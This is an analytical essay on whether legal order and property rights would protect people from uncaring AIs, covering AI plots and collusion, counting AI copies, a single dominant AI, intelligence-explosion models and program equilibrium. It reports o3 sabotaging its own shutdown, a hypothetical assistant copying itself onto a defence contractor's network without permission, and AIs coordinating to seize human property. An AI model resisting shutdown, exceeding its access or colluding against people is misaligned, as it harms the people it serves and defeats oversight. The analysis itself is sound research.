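The figures depend heavily on how likely recruits are to talk. At 1%, even a plot among 100 agents would probably stay secret. AIs that could verify each other's intentions might lower the risk of exposure further. Chiao (2024), in *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, counts difficulty in coordinating at scale among the human limitations that make law valuable. The risk would also change as the plot grew, because the fiftieth recruit would learn that 49 others had already joined and might think it safer to join them than to report them.

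Grace likewise expects that three agents with as much combined power as everyone else could organise a takeover more easily than millions of people could. So whether law stays in force depends more on how many independent AIs are at the top than on how much more powerful they are than people. Thousands of them could have a stable law among themselves while people had almost no power, but that law might not protect people.

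A plotter must keep his plan secret and also convince recruits that he will share the loot. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a leader who answers to nobody can attract only limited support, because his followers expect him to cheat them once he has won. He does better if he gathers them in a court or council that could bring him down for breaking his word. Even large-scale thieves therefore need some rules. This problem doesn't depend on the plotters being human, but plotters of any kind could overcome it by setting up such a council.

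Secret bribes make a legal order more fragile. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (2019) analyses groups that repeatedly divide a sum of money, where certain players can veto any division. Fairly equal divisions can last if everyone can see who broke them and punish the culprits later. But if coalition members can pay each other secretly, the players with a veto regain almost complete control.

### When a hundred copies count as one

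Applying these results requires counting the agents. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) describes how hard it is to distinguish AI individuals that have no fixed hardware and can be cloned or forked. One alternative is to count the basic computations that all the systems perform. That might indicate how much power AIs have, but a plot's success depends on how many of them might refuse to join.

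In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an AI assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home internet connection. Together with other companies' models, the copies end up using a defence contractor's network without permission, which is a crime. Arbel and colleagues would decide whether the copies are one culprit or seventeen by looking at the copies' goals.

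Whether the law has to treat two people as one agent or two depends on what they care about. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, Anna gets the blame whichever of them misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. Punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. Now suppose instead that both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants. Anna will gladly confess to Betty's crimes, and will give Betty her money before a court can seize it, so the law has to treat them as one agent.

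If 100 copies of a model all have the same goal, a plotter among them doesn't need to persuade the others or worry that they will expose the plot. Even copies with separate goals may not act independently. Suppose each works for a different owner and cares only about making that owner rich. If they all reason alike, either every copy that hears of the plot exposes it or none does, so the chance that it stays secret is back to 95% instead of 8%. For copies with different instructions and memories, the chance would be somewhere in between.

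Some evidence suggests that related models act alike. Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinated better than mixed groups did, without exchanging any messages that an outsider could intercept. Arbel and colleagues point to experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when told that this was their only copy. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models extend their self-concern to copies. The evidence for this is weak, because the models were also told that they would never run again, and that warning alone might explain the increase.

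AI agents with different brand names aren't necessarily independent, because they can run on the same model. Amazon's Alexa, for example, runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude. A world with millions of AI agents might therefore contain only three or four independent powers. If copies of one model held 60% of the power and acted together, they would be a single dominant AI and could ignore everyone else's commitment to the law.

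Arbel and colleagues suggest having AIs act through companies that people own and AIs run. An AI manager would want to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, because others might waste the company's money. Each company should then come to behave like a single agent with something to lose, and a court would know whom to fine. But the court might not know whether copies with the same goals were running two rival companies, and those copies could collude.

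### Whether law would hold without compassion

Exposure and precedent can protect people from uncaring AIs only if they do not depend on compassion. Sociopaths seem to offer a partial test. Grace thinks they are almost as safe to be around as other people, though they cheat more. But they live among kinder people, and might behave differently in a society of sociopaths. Grace expects that such a society could make up for some of the difference with stricter rules and closer monitoring, which are not worthwhile when few people cheat.

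Grace prefers to look at people whom most others wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, hated minorities and the dead. Her impression, which she had not researched in depth, is that they fare badly but usually much better than they would without law. A burglar in prison generally still owns his car, and a neighbour who takes it is a thief. From 1692 English Catholics had to pay the land tax at double the normal rate, yet many kept their estates. This fits her suggestion that a majority can easily steal from a minority under the guise of justice but finds it harder to steal without that pretext. The dead can't retaliate, and courts still carry out their wills, but they are a less useful test because their heirs are alive to complain.

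Other minorities have lost nearly everything. In 1938 the German government forced Jews out of their remaining businesses, and many other Germans bought the assets cheaply. The organisers didn't need secrecy, because they already controlled the state. Most of the buyers had little reason to fear that the precedent would be used against them, since the Nuremberg Laws had already defined who counted as a Jew. The majority had largely lost its compassion for the victims, and neither fear of exposure nor fear of precedent restrained it.

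Human feelings may also be part of what makes exposure dangerous. In *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, Hadfield and Weingast (2014) review experiments from many cultures that support Byrnes's claim that most people will punish a cheat even at a loss to themselves. They also review evidence that people obey rules more readily when they think the rules treat them fairly. If people report plots and help victims because they have a sense of fairness, AIs without one might do neither. Hadfield and Weingast object that theories built on such feelings don't explain where the feelings come from, and their own model doesn't rely on them. But people in the societies they cite as examples of law without central enforcement, including medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California, may have punished wrongdoers partly out of anger or sympathy.

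## Whether AIs that respect each other's property would respect human property

AIs that care nothing for one another might still maintain a legal order, but that order might not protect people. Members of a cartel, for example, can deal honestly with each other for years while cheating every customer. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that AIs would find it harder to respect only each other's property, because taking people's property would put their own at risk.

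His argument has four steps:

1. Complex economies need secure property. People who expect to lose what they earn or build stop working and investing.
2. If some owners seize everything that another group owns, the remaining owners fear that they could be next.
3. AIs that owned property would therefore lose by seizing human property. Their own holdings would be less safe, and they would find less to buy, because other owners would work and invest less.
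4. This is true even if human labour is worthless and people live on rent, interest and dividends. The harm comes from the other owners' fear, so it doesn't depend on anything the victims produce.

Salib and Goldstein also want AIs to own property, but they assume that AIs will still want to hire people. Assadi told Filan that his version does not need that assumption. Filan described a world around 2100 in which AIs do practically all the work while people live off the land and companies they own, and Assadi agreed that this was what he had in mind.

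Assadi doesn't expect the argument to work on every AI. An AI with the desires of the serial killer Jeffrey Dahmer would not care what happened to the economy. But many of the strange goals that worry safety researchers cost money to pursue. An AI that wanted only paperclips could earn wages, invest them and buy paperclips. It would join a revolution only if it expected to get more paperclips that way, after allowing for the risk of losing. Assadi also assumes that many AIs exist and that none can win alone. He puts the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Much of the remaining risk comes from the possibility of one AI getting far ahead of everyone else.

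Assadi's main example is Alaska. He estimates that everything in the state, apart from federal property, is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could pass a constitutional amendment stripping Alaskans of their rights, and would win if Alaskans fought back. Assadi grants that goodwill is part of the reason other Americans don't do this, but he thinks the bigger reason is that taking everything from Alaskans would destroy trust in property across the country and wreck the economy.

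The example is less impressive because each of the other Americans would get only about $3,000, once, which is a small gain compared with the harm of a civil war or even a small risk to a house and a pension. American households own well over $150 trillion, so Alaska is worth less than 1% of that. By contrast, people may still own most of the world when AIs first become able to take human property. Filan also pointed out that an ordinary American is in much the same position as an Alaskan, because a government that can strip one state of its rights can strip another, whereas an AI that does all the useful work is in a different position from a human who does none.

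### Hens, and people who produce nothing

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* contains the main objection to Assadi's second step. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine two AIs agreeing that neither will touch the other's things without first negotiating a trade. The AIs could keep this agreement without treating most of the Earth as the property of humans who couldn't do much to defend it. Neither AI would think the other a thief for taking human property, just as nobody thinks a farmer a thief for taking his hen's eggs. Yudkowsky and Soares see no contradiction in an AI that always honours other AIs' claims and never honours human ones, and they expect all the AIs to prefer this to pretending that humans own nearly everything.

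An AI's property might depend on human titles, whereas the farmer's title to his barn never depended on the hen owning anything. This difference helps Assadi's argument. An AI that bought a field from a woman owns it only because she did. Another AI may hold the mortgage on her house, or shares in a company that she partly owns. If the AIs cancelled all human titles, they would have to decide what became of these claims, and might quarrel over it. But capable agents could probably solve this problem by picking a date, confirming every sale made before it and dividing up whatever people still owned.

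Filan suggested that AIs could instead stop respecting the property of everyone who is unproductive, whether human or AI. Property is useful because it lets productive agents plan and invest, and people who produce nothing don't contribute to this. An AI with a job would have little reason to think that its own property would be taken next.

Assadi replied that the AI would not always have a job. Suppose there are three kinds of AI, A, B and C, ordered from weakest to strongest. A still does some of the work, but newer models will probably make it obsolete. It will then live off its savings, as people did when the AIs robbed them. A therefore has reason, even while it is working, to oppose a rule that idle owners forfeit their property.

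This depends on AI continuing to improve after it has overtaken people. Filan found that plausible, though he could imagine progress eventually running out. Assadi answered that even then an AI could lose its livelihood because tastes changed, as a maker of novelty wristbands does when children move on to another kind. He also asked why people couldn't upgrade themselves if AIs could avoid obsolescence that way. Filan suspected that upgrading would be harder for people, because engineers can design an AI from the start to be easy to upgrade.

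The strongest AIs might be confident of never becoming obsolete. Filan imagined that they made up 60% of the workforce and weaker AIs the other 40%. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might respond to a seizure of human property with something like a general strike, or at least refuse to work for the same wages. Filan noted that the strongest AIs could then rob the weaker ones too and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. But weaker AIs that saw this coming could wreck their own data centre and leave nothing to steal, Assadi said. The victors might also have to build replacements, because an economy may always need small, cheap models for repetitive jobs. Filan and Assadi did not settle how easy it would be to destroy such valuable computers.

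Obsolescence is a good reply to Filan's version of the objection, because a useful AI can become useless. It is a much weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, because an obsolete AI is still an AI and not a human. If the rule were that AIs keep their property for life and humans have none, model A could expect a secure retirement, and the weaker AIs would have no reason to strike. Similarly, many countries pay pensions to their own retired citizens and nothing to retired foreigners, and this doesn't make the citizens worry about their own pensions.

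### How large a share precedent can protect

A simple model shows how large a loss AIs would have to expect before they left human property alone. Suppose people own a share h of all wealth and n equally powerful AI groups split the rest equally. The groups can seize the human share at no cost and divide it equally, but each then expects to lose a fraction L of its holdings through later seizures and lost output. Each group has (1 − h)/n of all wealth if they leave human property alone, and expects to end up with (1 − L)/n if they seize it. Seizure therefore pays when L is less than h, regardless of the number of groups.

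With ten groups and total wealth of 1,000, the figures are as follows:

| Human share (h) | Each group's wealth before the seizure | Each group's wealth just after it | Seizure pays if each expects to lose less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| 10% | 90 | 100 | 10% |
| 1% | 99 | 100 | 1% |

Precedent protects a small human share of property more easily than a large one. If people own half of everything, each AI group doubles its wealth by seizing their share, and only the prospect of later losing at least half of the new total would deter it. If people own 1%, a group gains so little that a 2% chance of later losing everything is enough to deter it.

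Suppose a group sees a 5% chance that it will become a later victim and lose everything, and expects the scare to cost it another 2% of its holdings if it survives. Its L is then about 7%. It would leave people alone if they owned 1% of the world, but would join in robbing them if they owned 10%. This is worrying while people still own a great deal, although AIs would also depend more on human workers then. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property, because they will earn more than people and invest their earnings. Human wealth would then be less tempting relative to the risk, even if people were richer than they are today.

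L could be larger than it looks for agents that plan far ahead. If the seizure slowed growth from 3% a year to 2.9%, each group would be about 9% poorer after a century than it would otherwise have been. People could also increase the losses by fighting back. Assadi notes that weak groups, such as insurgents, often do a lot of damage before they lose. Filan adds that people could do more damage to AIs with very valuable equipment, unless those AIs were also much better at guarding it.

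L could also be close to zero. A group that is sure only humans will ever be victims has no later seizure to fear, and if all the other owners are equally sure, none of them will work or invest less. Then even 1% of the world is worth taking. Assadi and his critics disagree mainly about the size of L. Assadi thinks AIs that robbed people would frighten one another a lot, while Yudkowsky and Soares think they could do it without causing one another any fear.

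The model assumes that the groups decide together, but one of them might act alone. Filan suggested that each AI might have, say, a 0.5% chance of trying to expropriate someone, and that after the first attempt the others would have less reason to hold back. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least one would try would be about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning. He thought AIs might police one another to protect the system, as he thinks the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

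### What other owners did when governments seized property

Past seizures give some idea of how large L might be. Assadi relies most on War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from the peasants, suppressed private trade and hoped to abolish money. Assadi told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

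The economic historians Markevich and Harrison (2011) found a collapse on the same scale in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, which reconstructs Russia's national income year by year from production records. Within the later Soviet borders, national income was 82% of its 1913 level in 1917, 50% in 1918 and 38% in 1921. Large-scale industry produced 83% less in 1919 than in 1913.

Russia was also fighting a civil war, and its economy was already in crisis by October 1917, according to 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War. Markevich and Harrison still think confiscation did more damage than the fighting. Income fell fastest in 1918, a year before the worst of the battles, and the sectors the government nationalised accounted for most of the fall. Peasants had no reason to grow more than they could eat if the state was going to take the surplus. Harrison, in a shorter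 account, adds that the government intensified these policies as the war wound down in 1920, and that they clearly contributed to the famine of 1921. The economy began to recover in 1922, after the government allowed private trade again, and passed its 1913 level about five years later.

The Bolshevik case is strong evidence that economies need secure property, but we can learn little from it about whether robbing one group frightens the others, because the Bolsheviks took from almost everyone who owned anything productive. Peasants whose own grain had been taken didn't need to learn from the factory owners' losses that their property was insecure. AIs that planned to take human property while respecting each other's would be more selective.

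Governments often treat foreign companies selectively. In 2009 Ukraine shut all its gambling halls after a fire in a Russian-owned one killed nine people. Within a day almost half the casinos were reportedly open again, including other branches of the Russian firm. The Estonian company Olympic, which owned 24 casinos, could not legally reopen. It gave up after 27 days and put its losses at about $28 million. *Nationality and Leverage in a Globalized World*, the opening chapter of Rachel Wellhausen's *The Shield of Nationality*, describes this case and gives figures for the wider pattern. Between 1990 and 2013, governments in some 110 countries nationalised at least 150 foreign investments, and investors publicly sued them well over 550 times. Foreign companies nevertheless had $6.6 trillion invested in emerging economies by 2010.

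Wellhausen (2015) explains this by looking at who reacts when a government breaks a contract. Companies of the same nationality as the victim tend to leave or invest elsewhere, while companies from other countries mostly carry on. Firms from one country share treaties, diplomats and political ties, so a German firm learns much more about its own prospects when a government cheats another German firm than when it cheats an Estonian one. The victim's competitors may even benefit from the breach.

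This is probably the best evidence against Assadi's second step. The companies are calculating owners with good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, so they resemble uncaring AIs more than neighbours who feel sorry for each other do. They fear being next only when the victim resembles them in a way that affects their own risk. But most of these disputes concern one company at a time, and investors might react more widely if a government seized everything owned by foreigners of one nationality.

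Nazi Germany seized its Jewish citizens' property on a large scale. *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy* (Buchheim and Scherner 2006) argues that private property in German industry nevertheless remained more than a formality. Firms still had ample scope to plan their production and investment, and the state generally respected freedom of contract, even for war projects. The historian Peter Hayes calls claims of this kind "half-truths" and emphasises how far the state intervened in business. But the non-Jewish firms that lost some of their freedom lost it to the rearmament programme, not because the state had robbed Jewish firms.

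German output grew by more than 40% between 1933 and 1938, as the country rearmed and recovered from the Depression. The persecution of Jews did have an economic cost. Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021), in *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, estimated that large companies' expulsion of their senior Jewish managers cut the total value of listed firms by about 1.8% of Germany's gross national product. The affected firms did not recover for at least ten years, according to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, which has the same title.

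The 1.8% loss came from doing without skilled people, so AIs that robbed people who did no work would not suffer even that. Huber and colleagues compared firms that had lost Jewish managers with firms that had not, so their method could not detect a fear that affected every owner equally. The German seizures did spread later, but mainly to people the regime already treated as outsiders, such as Poles after the invasion of 1939.

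Uganda fits Assadi's argument better. In August 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave most of the country's Asians 90 days to leave, and his government handed their shops, factories and farms to soldiers and other Ugandans. That December it also took over British-owned companies and tea estates. British owners who had thought the first seizure did not threaten them were wrong. Uganda's output fell by about 5% between 1972 and 1975, but it is hard to say how much of this came from fear of further seizures, because the country had also lost many of its traders and manufacturers, and some of the new owners sold off the stock.

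### Conquered peoples

AIs and people may come to resemble two societies more than two groups of citizens in one society, and Assadi accepts that stronger societies have often robbed weaker ones. He argues that the stronger societies seldom took everything, and that doing so was usually against their own interests.

Assadi thinks the removal of the Cherokees was a mistake of this kind. In his account, President Thomas Jefferson wanted Indians to take up modern farming, so that they would need far less land and could give up the rest without harm. The Cherokees did so, and adopted a government modelled on the American one. Andrew Jackson then reneged on the policy. Assadi blames racism and the government's failure to keep settlers out, and argues that the removal harmed white Americans because tribes further west learned not to trust them.

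The contrast between the two presidents is too simple. Jefferson's administration promised Georgia in 1802 that it would extinguish Indian land titles there, and in 1803 Jefferson suggested letting influential Indians run into debt so that they would sell land to pay it off. Assadi is right that removal was expensive. The Seminoles of Florida fought removal for seven years, starting in 1835, and the war cost the federal government more than $30 million.

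When Georgia took Cherokee land, other Indians learned to fear for their property, but the white citizens who received the land did not conclude that the state might take their own farms next. Georgia gave the land away by lottery in 1832, while the Cherokees were still living on it. The Supreme Court ruled the same year that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, and the state ignored the ruling. This is close to the arrangement that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, in which one group has secure property and courts to defend it while another group is robbed. The Cherokees could farm, sign treaties and win a case in the highest court, so they had the abilities that dodos and ants lack.

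British India is a more hopeful example. Assadi points out that some Indian royal houses, such as Hyderabad's, kept their lands throughout British rule and lost them only in 1948, after independence. Indian princes still ruled about two-fifths of the territory in 1947. The precedent of earlier annexations seems to have helped them. In the 1840s and 1850s the East India Company annexed several states whose rulers had died without a natural heir, and resentment of these annexations contributed to the rebellion of 1857. The next year the British Crown promised to respect the rights of the remaining princes. But secure ownership did not always protect a landlord's income. In Bengal in 1793, the Company confirmed landlords' ownership and then claimed about nine-tenths of the rent they collected.

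The British also had uses for the people they ruled, as did other conquerors Assadi mentions. The Spanish made the Aztec royal family into nobles, partly because this made Mexico easier to run. By one account, the Mongols intended to kill the Chinese and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that they would gain more by letting the inhabitants work and taxing them. These are reasons to spare people whose work has value, so they don't support Assadi's fourth step, in which he wants to show that AIs would spare owners who produce nothing.

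Assadi concedes that Tasmania is the most plausible case in which taking everything benefited the takers. British colonists fought the Aboriginal Tasmanians in the 1820s and then exiled most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where many died. He considers it unusual because the gap in technology was enormous, the two peoples had never shared a legal system, and the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

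The Tasmanians could make a bargain and remember its terms. The colonial government sent George Augustus Robinson to negotiate with them, and he persuaded several bands to stop fighting. In 1846 eight exiled Tasmanians petitioned Queen Victoria, writing that they had made an agreement with the colony's governor and kept their side of it. The colonists failed to honour the agreement, and this did not make their own land titles any less secure.

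In most of these cases the fear of being next spread, but among people who resembled the victims. By Assadi's account, the removal of the Cherokees taught tribes further west to distrust the United States, and the East India Company's annexations alarmed other Indian rulers. Uganda is the exception, and even there the next victims were foreigners. If AIs behaved the same way, robbing humans would mainly frighten other humans rather than other AIs.

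### Making the line harder to draw

Assadi infers from this history that people are in most danger if a powerful and sharply separate society of AIs suddenly meets human society. He is more hopeful if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside organisations that also employ people. Grace reached a similar conclusion earlier. She says a clean division between humans and robots makes it easier for one side to plot to rob the other. Recruits expect everyone on their own side to join, so they are less afraid of being exposed. Owners on the safe side are also less afraid of being robbed next, because a robbery along an obvious boundary looks like a special case with a natural stopping point. She thinks people would be safer among a great variety of robots and human–robot combinations, with plenty of trade and friendship between them, and she warns against giving humans and robots separate laws.

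In the model, a blurred line between humans and AIs raises L. Suppose some people have replaced half their brains with machinery, and some AIs began as copies of human minds. An AI that joined an attack on "the humans" could not be sure where its allies would stop, or whether it counted as human itself.

Assadi doubts that the natural dividing line would fall between humans and AIs. The world has countless possible divisions, and most never lead to war. He can as easily imagine alliances of people and AIs fighting other such alliances. He makes an exception for AIs that people treat as slaves. In Haiti in 1804, after the slaves had won their freedom, Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the remaining French. Assadi fears that people would create a similarly hostile division between themselves and AIs by denying AIs all rights. State laws that declare AIs incapable of being persons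 arguably do this already, though present AIs are unlikely to resent them. He also allows that AIs might develop something like nationalism.

Living among non-Jews did not protect Germany's Jews. They were less than 1% of the population, and many had non-Jewish neighbours, business partners or spouses. The government still identified them, using records of their grandparents' religion, and in April 1938 it ordered them to register their assets. AIs would find it easier to separate humans from AIs, because a person and a computer program are much easier to tell apart than Jewish and non-Jewish Germans were. Human–machine combinations would complicate this only if there were many of them and they owned a lot of property.

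Variety among the possible victims can even make robbery safer for the robber. Wellhausen found that governments have more freedom to break contracts when their foreign investors come from many different countries, because they can do without one national group while the others stay. In a world with fifty kinds of AI, the AIs might likewise be able to rob one kind, or humans, if each kind protected only its own members.

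A direct financial stake might protect human property more dependably than a blurred boundary between human and AI property. An AI that has lent money to a thousand human homeowners loses its collateral if another AI takes their houses, even if it doesn't expect to be robbed itself. It would have reason to defend the owners unless the thief took over the mortgages.

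## Whether far more capable agents would need law at all

AIs' fear of being robbed next can protect people only if AIs want a legal order among themselves. Philosophers have often explained law as a remedy for human weaknesses, such as needing sleep and finding it easy to break promises. AIs without those weaknesses might manage without law, and people would then lose whatever protection it gave them.

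### Law as a remedy for human weakness

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed in *Leviathan* (1651) that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by teaming up with others who face the same danger, so nobody is strong enough to feel safe. Each person can hope to take what a neighbour has and must fear the same in return, so it is prudent to strike first and keep subduing others until none is a threat. Life under these conditions is so bad that everyone has reason to give up the freedom to take things, if others do too. Promising this isn't enough, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". People keep their word when they fear the consequences of breaking it, so Hobbes wanted a government strong enough to frighten everyone.

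An AI that nobody could harm would gain nothing from this bargain. But Hobbes counted alliances as part of a weak person's strength, so no single human would need to match an AI, as long as some coalition of people and rival AIs could destroy it. An AI would still be much harder to destroy than a king, because it would not need to sleep and could keep copies of itself in many countries.

In *Of Justice*, a section of his 1751 book on the principles of morals, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among people but too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thought people would owe these creatures "gentle usage" out of humanity, but not justice, and that the creatures could not own anything. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. If AIs became powerful enough, the woman with the house would be in the same position. She could keep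 it if the AIs were kind, but misaligned AIs might not be.

Hume thought animals were in this position, and he also mentioned two human groups. Europeans had been tempted to think themselves just as far above American Indians, and had abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them. In many nations women could own nothing. Men acting together were strong enough to keep things that way, but Hume observed that women's charm usually allowed them to "break the confederacy". Individual men cared more about particular women than about staying united with other men. People could divide AIs in the same way only if some AIs had ties to particular humans, through affection instilled by training or through money, like the AI that has lent to human homeowners.

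Hart drew on both philosophers in the chapter *Laws and Morals* of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He listed five plain facts that give people who want to survive a reason to have rules against violence and rules about property and promises. People can easily hurt one another, they are approximately equal, they care only so much about strangers, resources are scarce, and their understanding and willpower are limited. Hart stressed that these facts could have been different. Some animals have shells that protect them from their own kind, and people with such shells would have less need of a rule against killing. He also imagined a few individuals who were immensely stronger than everyone else and needed little rest. They would have much to gain from attacking others and little to gain from compromise.

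AIs might be free of some of these limits but not others. They could be hard to hurt, far stronger than people and very good at planning, yet still want more than the world contains. Hume thought property would be pointless if everyone already had more than enough, but an AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible would never have enough. It would have a motive to take things without the weakness that gives people a reason to hold back. Hart added that a society must offer mutual protection to some of its members but need not offer it to all, as slave-owning societies showed.

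Law also makes up for weaknesses in human judgement. In a February 2024 lecture at Oxford, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene*, the University of Toronto legal philosopher Vincent Chiao argued that general rules are valuable because people can handle only so much information, are prone to bias and favouritism, and find it hard to coordinate in large numbers. Agents without these limits have less reason to value the rule of law. The lecture is now the last chapter of a Routledge collection edited by Olsen, Slosser and Ravn, which Chiao's University of Toronto page lists as *Artificial Intelligence, Humans, and the Law*.

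Hume had similarly argued that an infinitely intelligent ruler could decide case by case and give the most property to the most virtuous. He thought people need fixed rules because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates their own. Endicott and Yeung (2021) discuss a modern version, the "putative promise" that big data could replace general rules with rights and duties computed for each person.

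Having an AI decide each case on its merits might work better than a speed limit. A limit of 30 miles an hour treats an experienced driver at noon and a tired one in fog alike, and an AI could tell each of them a safe speed. But property law protects a homeowner by applying a general rule, which lets her keep her house without proving that she makes good use of it. An AI judging her case on its merits might conclude that the land would be more useful as the site of a data centre.

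Chiao's argument is weaker if there are many advanced AIs, because each would have to deal with others as clever as itself. The best chess programs beat every human player but can't foresee everything another program will do. Similarly, AIs could outgrow every human limit Chiao mentions and still find one another hard to predict, in which case general rules might be useful to them too.

### One AI stronger than everyone else

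Hume also described people who could each survive and reproduce alone. He thought they would have no use for justice, because they would gain nothing by not harming others. A single dominant AI would be in much the same position. It would have no partners to reassure or rivals to fear, and no coalition could help its victims. Assadi accepts this. He writes that if an AI could kill everyone by itself and develop nanotechnology in three days, it would have no practical reason not to steal everything.

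In the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares count any amount of computing machinery as one AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". A million copies with one goal might need rules about which of them may use a certain computer, but these rules would do little to protect people. Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether a single AI will come to dominate, and they object to relying on a plan that works only if that doesn't happen.

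By Hobbes's reasoning, even an AI that wasn't greedy would have reason to seek this position if it couldn't trust its rivals, because subduing them would make it safer. Trying would be dangerous as long as the rivals together were stronger than it, so an AI would have good reason to stay within the law if its lead were small, but not if its lead were enormous. A lot therefore depends on how quickly a small lead can become an enormous one.

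### How suddenly an AI could pull ahead

Writers who expected a single AI to take over usually imagined a feedback loop in which AIs improve AI software and the better AIs then improve it faster. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth model this loop with a number, r. Assadi summarizes r as the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency here means how much useful work AIs get out of a given amount of computing.

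Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Doubling software efficiency then doubles the amount of research they do each month, but the next improvement may also be harder to find. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and every doubling takes equally long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, the later ones go as follows:

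| r | Time for the second doubling | Time for ten doublings (about a 1,000-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | about 1,000 years |
| 0.8 | 14 months | 25 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11 months | 6 years |
| 2 | 8 months | 3 years and 4 months |

When r is above 1, progress keeps speeding up until it hits some limit. Davidson and Eth call this a software intelligence explosion. When r is below 1, progress gradually dies out.

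The value of r also determines what happens to a lead. Suppose a rival has just as many chips but is always exactly six months behind. If r is 1, the leader's software stays about 1.4 times as efficient as the rival's. If r is 2, it starts out 1.3 times as efficient, reaches about five times after three years, and reaches about fifty times four months later. By the time the danger was obvious, the rival might already be too weak to do anything about it.

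Assadi finds the evidence about r very noisy. The estimate he trusts most is also the lowest, and it comes from computer chess, where researchers could count the changes programmers made to Stockfish over time. In fields with good measurements, such as soybean yields, r is typically below 1, though estimates for semiconductors run from 2.5 to 5. He guesses that r for AI in recent years is about equally likely to be above or below 1. But AI companies were also adding chips and data in those years, and in a software explosion there would be no time to build many more chips. AIs would also have to produce their own data, and they can't discover new facts about geography without observing the world, as they can about chess. For these reasons Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 5 to 10%.

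Davidson is less doubtful. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), he and Tom Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that, once AI had fully automated AI research, more than three years' worth of progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

Assadi published his estimate around the start of 2026, and AI took over a good deal of AI research during the year. Anthropic estimated in September that its Claude models had led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. In November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had changed his mind and now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years. Later that month, in a debate Patel published as *AI researchers debate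 what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil tends not to expect short timelines, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His 20% is not directly comparable with Assadi's figure, which covers only explosions driven by software, but it is at least twice as high and applies to only a couple of years.

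Others expect a slower transition. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) takes automated AI research seriously but argues that people and organisations will set the pace of AI's effects. Assadi expects gradual change for a related reason, that AIs are good and bad at different things from people. He pointed out in January 2026 that the best models could solve olympiad problems but couldn't change a light bulb. He therefore expects a long period in which AIs need human partners and get used to owning things under human law. The gaps are closing, though. By November, a general-purpose language model could steer a simulated humanoid robot through 61 of 100 test episodes, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

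Slow progress would help people only if it left several independent AIs in place. Intelligence explosions at three companies within the same week might produce three AIs that still had to take one another into account. Gradual progress over twenty years could end with one dominant AI if the others sold out to it, merged with it or fell behind. The AI's long experience of living under human law would then give it no reason to keep obeying.

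### Programs that read each other's code

Even several equally powerful AIs might not need law if they had a better way to trust one another. Hobbes thought people needed a government because they couldn't rely on each other's promises, but computer programs can sometimes solve that problem without a government.

Suppose two AIs each own a warehouse full of chips and can raid the other's, once and in secret. If neither raids, each gets 3. If both do, each gets 1. If only one does, the raider gets 5 and the victim gets 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and since the AIs will never meet again, neither has to worry about its reputation. Each does better by raiding, whatever the other does, so both raid and end up with 1.

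In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz let each player hand its decision to a program that can read the other player's program. Both AIs could then submit the same program, which leaves the warehouse alone if the other program is identical and raids it otherwise. The programs match, so neither raids and both AIs get 3. If one AI secretly submitted a raiding program instead, the programs would not match, so the other would raid too and the cheat would get 1. Neither AI gains by switching programs, so honesty is an equilibrium in a single encounter without any police.

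Requiring an exact match makes the scheme brittle, because one extra space in the code would stop two otherwise identical programs from cooperating. Later researchers found sturdier versions. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues (2014), describes programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate with them. The paper uses a theorem of logic to show that two such programs will cooperate even if their code looks quite different. Yudkowsky co-wrote it, and it gives some mathematical support to his prediction that AIs will have ways of trusting one another that people lack.

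Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead of proof. Suppose a program cooperates one time in twenty, and otherwise simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a further simulation. All the programs above it then copy that choice, so both sides cooperate. A program that always raids would still face a raid in return nineteen times out of twenty.

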